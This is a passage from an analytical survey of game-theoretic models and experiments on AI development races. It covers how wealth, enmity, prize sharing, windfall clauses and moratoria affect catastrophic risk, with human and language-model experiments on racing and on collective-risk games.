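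Currie bases his estimate that enmity is 0.2 to 0.3 on Japan, which lost the Second World War but by 1980 had about 77 percent of the output per person of the United States. This is only one example, and an unusually mild one, because it measures the loser's position after 35 years of peace and leaves out the people who died in the war. *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers completely, which is another reason to think enmity may be low. But a government that expects to be dominated if it loses will race even if its fear is mistaken.

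With logarithmic utility and an enmity of 0.3, doubling the lead from 1.8 to 3.6 units would let the leader choose the planner's level of AI use and still win. This would improve safety far more than making everyone ten times richer.

### Why a poorer follower races harder

So far both teams have been equally rich. Currie also considers a follower whose people start out poorer. Like the poorer societies in Jones's model, these people accept more danger for extra consumption, so the leader has to use more AI to discourage them.

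If the follower's people consume a tenth as much as the leader's, the leader in the logarithmic example has to use 163 units of AI instead of 140, and the chance of survival falls from 25 to 20 percent. With γ = 2 and a follower half as rich as the leader, the leader has to continue until consumption has grown about sevenfold instead of 3.6-fold, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 12 to 18 percent.

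The leader's own wealth has no effect on where the race stops. The leader always prefers winning to losing, because it faces less danger and consumes more when it stays ahead than when it lets the follower overtake. It therefore does whatever is needed to discourage the follower, and how much is needed depends on how much the follower has to lose. If the United States led and China followed, growth in China would make the race safer, but growth in the United States alone would not.

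In an extreme case, the follower is so poor that it races without expecting to win. Its threat to overtake forces the leader to use more AI, which also raises the follower's consumption. Such a follower values growth so much more than safety that it wants more AI use than the race would otherwise produce.

Currie suggests that the size of the lead may reflect how much richer the leader is. A larger lead makes overtaking more dangerous, but it would then also mean that the follower is poorer and more desperate. In his main example, raising the lead from 1.8 to 2.8 units cuts AI use by about 71 units, while the follower's greater poverty adds back only 1.

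A poor country may also be less able to race. AI use is free in this model, whereas a real follower has to buy chips and electricity. The model therefore shows that poverty can make a country more willing to gamble, but not whether the country can afford to. China has lower incomes per person than the United States, but its government can spend enormous sums, so the low incomes that could make its people more willing to gamble may not limit what the state can spend.

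### When losing costs more than consumption

Wealth ends the race in these examples because it makes the loser comfortable. But a government that fears conquest has greater concerns than its citizens' consumption. It may care about its independence, its political system, or being more powerful than its rival. Even if growth makes both countries richer, only one can be more powerful than the other.

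One way to include this is to suppose that losing takes away a fixed share of the value of life, however rich the loser is. The thesis doesn't work this case out, but the calculation is short. If u is the value of a year of the winner's life and L is the share that the loser gives up, the follower races when

u × e^(−σ × lead) > u × (1 − L)

The u appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

L > 1 − e^(−σ × lead)

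With Currie's hazard and lead, the right-hand side is about 1.8 percent. A follower who thinks defeat would make life more than 1.8 percent worse will race, however rich they are. Greater wealth makes the follower more afraid of dying, but it also raises the value of what defeat would take away, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A threshold of 1.8 percent is very low, since people who fight for their country's independence often accept a much higher risk of death. If a government considers defeat half as bad as death, the leader needs a lead of 69 units instead of 1.8 before the follower will give up. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's model, Shulman described states that treat falling hopelessly behind in technology as comparable to global destruction. For such states, L is close to 1, and hardly any danger would stop them.

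Suppose defeat reduces well-being by the same amount whether people are rich or poor. Wealth then has some effect, because richer people have more to lose by dying. With γ = 2, however, the value of a year of life is already 6 out of a possible 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise the smallest loss of power worth racing over by only a sixth. The ceiling on utility makes people much less interested in extra consumption, but it also limits how much more they can value their lives. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so enough growth would end the race.

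If a loss of power takes a fixed share of the value of life, the race can still end, but only if it becomes too dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each further cut in safety gives up a larger proportion of the safety that remains, so the follower eventually stops. In Currie's main model, the added danger is always 1.8 percent, so a follower who is willing to race once is willing to race forever. Currie expects that in practice rising danger, rather than rising wealth, would do the most to discourage a follower. When the loser gives up a share of the value of life instead of a share of consumption, his formula for a race in which each unit of AI use is more dangerous than the last has no term for wealth.

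### Making defeat easier to accept

A leader can also discourage a follower from racing by spending more on safety. In Currie's second model, teams divide their output among consumption, AI development and safety. The leader moves first, and the follower then decides whether to race. If the follower loses, it still has to live with the leader's AI, so it is more willing to accept defeat when the leader has spent a lot on safety.

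The leader can deter the follower from racing by spending heavily on AI development, which makes overtaking expensive, or by spending more on safety, which makes the follower less afraid of losing. If the leader develops AI slowly, it needs to spend a great deal on safety to deter the follower. In the example, the leader spends a moderate amount on both. The race can lead to more safety spending than a planner would choose, but the total risk is still higher because the AI arrives sooner, leaving less time for safety work.

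Currie sets the cost of computing power for the follower at 1.6 times the leader's, based on the American advantage over China. He imagines China asking for extra safety measures in return for not racing, and the United States agreeing because the measures would be cheaper than developing AI even faster. Wealth could then reduce risk in another way, since a rich leader could more easily afford the safety spending. But the model fixes each team's output at 1, so it can't show how large this effect would be. It also assumes that the follower can see how much the leader spends on safety and trusts that the spending works, since otherwise the follower would have no reason to be reassured.

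### Whether AI developers are in this kind of race

Companies can have the same reasons to race as countries. In a 2025 comment on the forum post *What if we just didn't build AGI*, Shulman argued that a company a few months behind may lose money on every sale while the leader earns large profits. Its managers may also distrust their rivals and fear what they would do with a powerful AI. If they expect someone else to take the risk anyway, they count only the small amount they add. Each company then takes the others' risk as given and adds a little more. Ten additions of 1.8 percent each, for example, produce a total risk of about 16 percent.

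Shulman did not expect these companies to give up AI if they could coordinate, but he thought most leaders who believed they were close to building it would want a year or two for safety testing. On this view, the promise of wealth and longer lives may explain why they are building AI, but competition explains why they don't take the extra time.

Another commenter replied that the people who run AI companies would die in a catastrophe too, and that everyone would share in much of the benefit from AI. Most company leaders seemed to the commenter to want ordinary profits, not domination. The commenter added that if companies wanted to go slower but felt trapped, they should have been asking governments to slow everyone down, and saw no sign that they were.

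In July 2026, Axios reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought companies might have to slow development so that society could adjust. This followed a security breach that led OpenAI to pause its training. By September, the heads of four leading developers had endorsed a slowdown. Their endorsement supports Shulman's account, though endorsing a slowdown is much easier than obeying a binding limit. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

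A government that wants safety can restrain its own companies more easily than a foreign rival. Shulman pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could each stop their companies from racing recklessly if they thought the danger serious enough, but they would need to be much more convinced to do this while the other country was still racing. Richer voters could therefore make competition between American companies safer by demanding regulation, but have little influence on competition with China. Shulman also opposed an early pause by the United States alone, because it would shorten the American lead and leave less time for safety work later. In the race models, too, a smaller lead means more danger.

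Rushing may also be a mistake even for someone who cares only about winning. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race without a good selfish reason. According to an article in Time, the answer depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how rivals respond, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. The inequality for L also allows this. If overtaking the leader added a 20 percent risk of death, a follower who thought defeat would make life 10 percent worse should let the leader win, whether its people were rich or poor.

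## How the size and sharing of the prize affect a race

So far, growing richer has mostly meant having more before the race begins. AI could also raise the prize, which is what the first developer gains over the others. A company with large profits has more to lose in a catastrophe, but it has more reason to keep racing if it expects its next system to multiply those profits. Growth driven by AI can raise both current wealth and the prize, so its effect on the race depends on which rises faster.

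Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, give a simple rule for comparing the two. In their model, two companies develop a technology, and every advance carries some chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits for good. Once both stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have already built. A company whose rival has stopped should continue only while

yearly percentage rise in its profit > yearly hazard

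Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, and another year of development would add $1 billion. It would continue if the hazard were below 10 percent a year. If it already earned $100 billion and expected the same extra $1 billion, it would stop at any hazard above 1 percent. But if the extra profit also grew tenfold, the threshold would return to 10 percent.

The same rule limits how long two active companies keep developing, if each sees immediately when the other stops. In one version of the model, better technology cuts the companies' production costs. They develop for up to 0.6 of a period in a market of 5 units but stop immediately in a market of 9, because companies in the larger market have better margins and so gain proportionally less from lower costs. In another version, the companies divide a prize, and its size makes no difference because doubling it doubles both the gain from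 continuing and the loss from a disaster. How long they develop depends much more on how a lead affects the division. They develop for at most 1.0 period if they split the prize evenly whatever their technology, but for up to 3.5 periods if a one-period lead wins 73 percent of it.

### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, argues that the size of a catastrophe may not affect the race at all. Two rivals decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. AGI is worth V, works safely with probability p, and costs I to deploy. If it fails, each rival loses D. The rival that comes second gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

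First: (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

Second: S × p × V − (1 − p) × D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − p) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Going first is better whenever

(1 − 2S) × p × V > I

however terrible the catastrophe would be.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how valuable AGI must be for each statement to become true. In this example, AGI has an 80 percent chance of working and costs $1 trillion to deploy, and the loser gets nothing.

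| | Catastrophe costs each rival $20 trillion | Catastrophe costs each rival $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Going first is better than coming second | $1.25 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| The first to deploy expects a gain | $6.25 trillion | $11.25 trillion |
| The two rivals together expect a gain | $11.25 trillion | $21.25 trillion |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region." In the first column, if AGI is worth $3 trillion, the rival that deploys first expects to lose $2.6 trillion and the one that comes second expects to lose $4 trillion, so each would rather go first.

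As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, valuing life more highly doesn't change the outcome here. D would rise, but the rivals would still deploy at $1.25 trillion. Growth that made AGI itself more valuable would bring them to that point sooner.

Worry about catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose each rival thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, but the other's only 70 percent. Each then believes that going first would prevent $2 trillion of expected damage at a cost of $1 trillion, so it would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop the other from going first.

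However, the catastrophe cancels out only because Tan compares deploying first with being beaten. If neither rival deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing $2.6 trillion. A rival that trusted the other to wait should therefore wait too. Tan acknowledges that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint can be stable when misaligned AI would cost more than first place is worth. Tan replies that the study describes a choice made before the race starts, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other is accelerating. Tan's result therefore applies to rivals who no longer expect each other to hold back.

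Sharing the prize makes going first less urgent. With a catastrophe cost of $20 trillion, giving the loser 44 percent would raise the point at which the rivals deploy from $1.25 trillion to $11.25 trillion, where deployment is worthwhile for both together. The general formula for this share is

S = (1 − p) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − p) × D)

It approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse. With an exactly even split, neither rival has a reason to pay the cost of going first.

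Tan also suggests making developers post a deposit, which they would lose if they deployed an unsafe system. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice D, or $40 trillion in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this, but a smaller deposit would still help. In Tan's formula, a $5 trillion deposit would raise the rivals' threshold for deploying to $2.5 trillion.

### A model in which both states pause

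*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

Roussel and colleagues give a safe victory a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of −C. When the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0, so C is the difference in value between defeat and catastrophe divided by the difference between victory and defeat. The table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states.

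| Value of a safe defeat | Role of luck in who wins | C needed for a joint pause to hold | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0 | Moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | Low | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. Sharing matters here too, because a joint pause can hold at about half the previous C if the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning (last row).

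When the states are unevenly matched, the one that is behind is harder to restrain, as in Currie's model. If luck plays little role and the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses at any C above 1.4, while the follower keeps racing until C reaches 3.6.

Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues mainly about whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. In Tan's basic model, the risk depends on when someone deploys AGI, not on who does it, so stepping aside doesn't reduce the risk. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses might still win, and its victory would be safe. If racing and pausing carried the same 15 percent risk, C would cancel in the moratorium model too, and both states would always race.

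Each assumption is extreme. A careful developer can probably reduce the danger somewhat, and a pause is unlikely to remove it. If pausing cut the risk only to 5 percent and slowed a state just as much, the C needed for a joint pause in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.7. A joint pause would then be harder to achieve but still possible.

Because C is a ratio, greater wealth favours a pause only if it increases the harm from a catastrophe proportionally more than it increases the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues argue that since 2023 governments and the public have come to see losing control of AI as more harmful. But they do not estimate C, so it is unclear whether any state is close to pausing.

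### When companies can hold back together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. The companies can race or informally agree to keep pace with safety research.

Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety advances half as fast as AI can, and the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The model then gives these results:

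- If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, the companies can't sustain a slow pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable.
- Above 10 percent, a permanent race is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

The risk of catastrophe affects a company's choice here because slowing down can lead its rival to slow down too. But a bigger gain from progress makes restraint harder. If a year of development raised a company's profit by 30 percent instead of 20, the two hazard limits would rise to 10 and 15 percent, and the companies could no longer hold back together at a hazard of 8 percent. Faster safety research lowers both limits, so a rich society could make restraint easier by paying for more of it.

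Restraint also depends on how quickly companies notice that a rival has sped up. If they discount future profits by 25 percent a year and the hazard is 7 percent, they can keep a slow pace even if each can hide its progress for 2.4 years. At a hazard of 5.5 percent, they can tolerate at most about six months of hidden progress. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops can't start again, slow detection can lead both companies to continue until disaster is certain.

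### Three laboratories and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of the prize from the effect of shared danger. It models the same transition to superhuman AI as Gan's earlier scenario, with three laboratories choosing how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If there is no catastrophe, each laboratory keeps a certain value, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times that value. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everything for all three.

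The racing laboratories use half of their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three to maximize their combined value. Under that rule, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. It falls to about 4 percent if every laboratory also raises the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. If they raise the safety share without the common rule, they race harder and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 percent.

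Besides wanting their profits sooner, developers race because they are competing for the prize and because each ignores the part of the danger from its speed that falls on everyone else, called the hazard externality. With three developers, that part is two-thirds of the danger each creates.

Gan measures these forces by how much another month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. Under the common rule, the month must lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by 0.25 percentage points to make up for the delay in profits. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger requires a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points. The contest adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

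| | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if the hazard externality is removed first. The contest and the externality multiply each other's effects, since a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take much larger risks for the same prize.

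The size of the prize matters only relative to what the laboratories keep no matter who wins. The next table uses Gan's results to show what happens when either amount triples.

| What changes | Prize compared with what each laboratory keeps | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 times | 50% | 75% |
| What each keeps triples | Equal | 8% | 49% |
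| The prize triples | 9 times | 95% | 81% |
| Both triple | 3 times | 50% | 75% |

Greater existing wealth slows this race, and a larger potential gain speeds it up. If both rise in the same proportion, the speed doesn't change. The wealth effect could also slow the race if what a laboratory keeps includes the lives of its owners and staff, although Gan doesn't model this.

All of these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk again come from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model can't be used to estimate how strong the real contest is. If the risk from racing is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for between 20 and 69 percent of the difference, depending on the order. If the risk is below about 12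 percent, the assumed race wouldn't be stable however strong the contest was.

One laboratory can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. If all three published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In the model, they would then slow to the common rule's pace voluntarily. Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

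### Cheaper computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe. When computing power gets cheaper, identical developers buy more of it for both purposes, so risk can rise or fall.

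Suppose that quadrupling computing power doubles performance, and that quadrupling safety work doubles the odds of avoiding disaster. Cheaper computing power then makes the race safer if doubling performance cuts those odds by less than half, and more dangerous if it cuts them by more than half.

The same calculation applies if a richer world raises both the prize and the cost of a disaster. In the paper's formulas, doubling both has the same effect on developers' choices as halving the price of computing power. Greater wealth could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

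By contrast, a large enough subsidy to a single developer leaves its rivals unable to compete and lets it spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy may instead increase the risk, even if it goes to a developer somewhat more careful than its rivals, because the rivals may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found this by solving the model for many sets of numbers, so the patterns haven't been proved in general. The results also depend on the prize being fixed. A developer that profits from better performance even without rivals would have less reason to use its advantage to improve safety.

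### Promising to share the gains

Tan suggests a windfall clause as one way to share the prize. Under such a clause, AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *windfall clause*. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked out a version in which the obligation depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy:

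| Part of the company's profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion, or about 10 percent of its profits. Signing early is still fairly cheap. For a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of ever reaching that level, the promise would cost about $650 million in present value, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

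O'Keefe and colleagues hope that sharing profits across borders would make countries compete less fiercely for the benefits of AI. This would be harder to achieve with a national tax, though they accept that taxes might be better overall. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a profit-sharing promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. A company that shares in a rival's success has more reason to prefer the rival's victory to a disaster, which amounts to having less enmity.

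The proposed payments look too small to stop the kind of race Tan describes. In the earlier example, the loser had to receive 44 percent of the prize. Under the proposed rates, a company would give away that share only if its profits exceeded about 57 percent of gross world product. The money would also go to humanity in general, so a losing company or country would receive only part of it.

Companies might also break their promises. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about creative accounting and contractual loopholes, and think careful drafting would solve only some of the problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* is more encouraging. In its model, companies that join early don't want to withdraw once they learn more about their rivals' capabilities. That makes the promise credible, but only if the model describes their incentives correctly.

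Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, objects that the clause could reward managers for speed. A chief executive normally has a personal claim to only a few percent of a company's profits, but might control half if managers choose where the donations go. Managers couldn't buy luxuries with the money, but they could fund political causes, which many very rich people care about more. A manager who disagrees with a rival's politics would then have an extra reason to win, and shareholders in the losing companies would have less to console them.

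A commenter replied that the original proposal sends the money to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks answered that no company known to have made such a promise had set up a binding trust, and that managers would have great influence over the trust's design. Larks would prefer companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as everyone in the world, with each person receiving an equal amount of cash. Managers would then gain less influence by winning, although those who want to decide how people use AI would still have a reason to hurry.

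## Experiments on racing and shared risk

The race models assume that rivals weigh the danger against the prize and choose whatever benefits them most. Researchers can test this by having people play a simplified race game for money. Other experiments remove the rivalry and ask a group to pay to prevent a loss that all members would share, which shows how rich and poor players split the cost.

### People in a small AI race

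In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished. Participants played in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and players never knew which round would be the last. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 units each.

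Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table gives the expected earnings under these rules for a race of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
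|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

At the two higher risks, a pair did much better if both players always chose Safe, but players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Each had a strong incentive to do so, because choosing Unsafe just once won the whole prize if the other player always chose Safe. When the maximum risk was 60 percent, that single choice carried a risk of only 7 percent.

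Fernández Domingos and Han planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups and found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent group later. Its players chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Players who took the guaranteed 28 units were about as likely to choose Unsafe later as those who took the riskiest gamble.

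In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players ignored an increase in the chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent. That increase raises a player's expected loss by half, as would giving the player 50 percent more to lose. Players might ignore having more to lose too, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that richer rivals will be more careful. But the experiment didn't vary how much players had to lose, so this is a guess.

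### Does falling behind make people less careful?

Fernández Domingos and Han took their paper's title from a result they looked for after their planned comparisons found nothing. Being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent, which would raise a 56 percent chance to 63 percent. The evidence is thin. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). It also applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. If both had chosen Unsafe, the player in front was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

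The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In a simpler version of the analysis, a player with a 40 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe had about a 60 percent chance after the rival chose Unsafe. Players seem to have copied each other more than they responded to the score.

Players who fell behind also had a financial reason to choose Unsafe. Someone who expected to lose earned an extra 1.4 units a round that way and risked nothing, because setbacks didn't affect losers. In a real AI catastrophe, the loser would die too, so the experiment probably exaggerates how reckless those who fall behind would be.

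If relative position matters more than absolute wealth, general growth would do little to calm a race, just as it does nothing when defeat takes away a fixed share of the value of life. But the experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of wealth, because all players started with nothing and competed for the same prize. It also doesn't test Currie's prediction that poorer laggards race harder, since its laggards were behind in steps, not poorer at the start.

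The winner also earned far more than the loser. If both players chose Unsafe in all nine rounds of a race, except for one Safe choice by the loser, the winner made about 118 units before any setback and the loser about 17, or 86 percent less. Currie guesses that the loser of the real AI race would get 20 to 30 percent less than the winner. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people took more risks when the winner got more of the prize, so a smaller gap might have made their players more careful.

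Fernández Domingos and Han describe direct evidence on technology races as limited, and the closest earlier study they name is a patent-race experiment that Zizzo published in 2002. Their own results don't show whether richer players race less. An experiment that varied starting wealth or the size of the prize would be much more useful for answering that question.

### Language models in the same race

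In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5 nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4 nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

The next table shows how five of the models responded to the danger. The figures for people leave out the first round.

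| Player | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models took more risks than people but adjusted their choices much more to the level of risk. Claude Opus 5 adjusted the most, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. That policy also earns the most for two identical players, because choosing Unsafe together earns slightly more than choosing Safe together at 10 percent risk and far less at 90 percent.

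People varied much more than any model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People's play covered all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two. GPT-5.4 nano came closest to the human average, but its choices were only weakly related to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices.

Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, while GPT-5.4 nano's choices hardly changed. When the prompt described GPT-5 nano's company as run by someone who liked risk, the leaders chose Unsafe more often than the players behind them. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because choosing Unsafe helped put those players in the lead. Unsafe choices also helped people take the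 lead in the human experiments, which could hide part of the effect of falling behind.

Changing the description of the imagined executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A language model has no consumption of its own to protect, so if a company lets one make its decisions, the owners' wealth will affect how cautious those decisions are only by changing what the owners tell the model to do.

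It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of them. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the effect of a move only 22 percent of the time and expected earnings 17 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but their choices alone can't show whether they were calculating or reacting to words like "Unsafe".

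### Paying to avert a shared loss

The race experiment leaves out the danger that a developer creates for everyone else. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, devised a game about that kind of danger. Six players each receive €40 and have ten rounds to put €120 together into a common fund. If they succeed, each player keeps whatever they haven't contributed. If they fail, they may lose all of that money in a simulated catastrophe.

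Even when the catastrophe was 90 percent likely, only about half of the groups reached the target. Each player would keep €20 if everyone paid €20, but could expect to keep only €4 if nobody paid. Groups failed because players hoped that others would pay, or doubted that others would.

Later researchers gave some players more money than others. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues had 240 students play with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, so the poor entered the fourth round with €28 and the rich with €40. The rich players were meant to represent countries that had grown rich without paying for their emissions.

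Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal ones. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time. When players could announce how much they intended to give, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded. The announcements weren't binding, but players mostly kept to them.

In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) found that inequality made no difference to success. They ran the game with 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, with a 90 percent chance of catastrophe. Some groups had €40 per player, and others had endowments ranging from €20 to €60. Every group reached the target. The higher risk may explain part of the contrast with Tavoni's students, who had little to gain from cooperating. In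 their equal groups, a player could expect €17 if nobody contributed and €20 if everyone did. But Milinski's groups faced the same 90 percent risk as the Barcelona players and did much worse, so the kind of people who play must matter too.

### What richer players gave

*When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 60 groups of four. In each group, two players had £20 and two had £10. The players had to contribute £30 in total to avoid a 50 percent chance of losing the rest of their money. The table compares the three experiments. For the students in Tavoni's experiment, the shares are calculated from the reported averages and count only the money that players still controlled after the third round.

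| Experiment | Richest players | Poorest players | Share given by the richest | Share given by the poorest | Unequal groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues | €40 | €28 | about 39% | about 25% | 2 of 10, or 6 of 10 with announcements |
| Vicens and colleagues | €60 | €20 | 47% | 71% | all |
| Malthouse and colleagues | £20 | £10 | 48% | 62% | 75% to 90% |

If safety were a luxury in these games, richer players would give a larger share of their money. They did so only in Tavoni's experiment, where the poor had already paid €12 each and many people thought the rich should catch up. In the other two experiments, the rich gave more money but a smaller share. In Barcelona, for example, players with three times as much money gave only twice as much.

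The rules explain some of this. Players in Barcelona could give at most €4 a round, so someone with €60 could never give more than two-thirds of it, while someone with €20 could give everything. Ideas about fairness probably explain more. If all players in Barcelona gave the same amount, each had to give €20 to reach the target. If all gave the same share of their money, the poorest had to give €10 and the richest €30. The poorest gave about €14 and the richest about €28, and both amounts are between those two standards. The same is true of contributions in Malthouse's experiment. Players in both experiments seem to have been deciding how to split the total fairly, and how much each of them stood to lose may have mattered little.

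People's stated principles poorly predicted what they paid. Two-thirds of the players in Barcelona agreed that contributions should be proportional to wealth. Among players with €60, those who firmly supported this principle gave about €26, less than both their proportional share of €30 and the €30.50 given by the rest.

The studies also differed in whose contributions separated successful groups from failed ones. In Tavoni's unequal groups, early contributions from the rich helped. Rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the first free round in groups that went on to succeed, and €2.06 in groups that failed. In Malthouse's groups, contributions from the poor mattered more. Poor players gave 68 percent of their money in successful groups and 40 percent in failed ones, while rich players gave 49 and 41 percent. Neither pattern supports relying on rich players to pay for safety simply because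 they have the most to lose.

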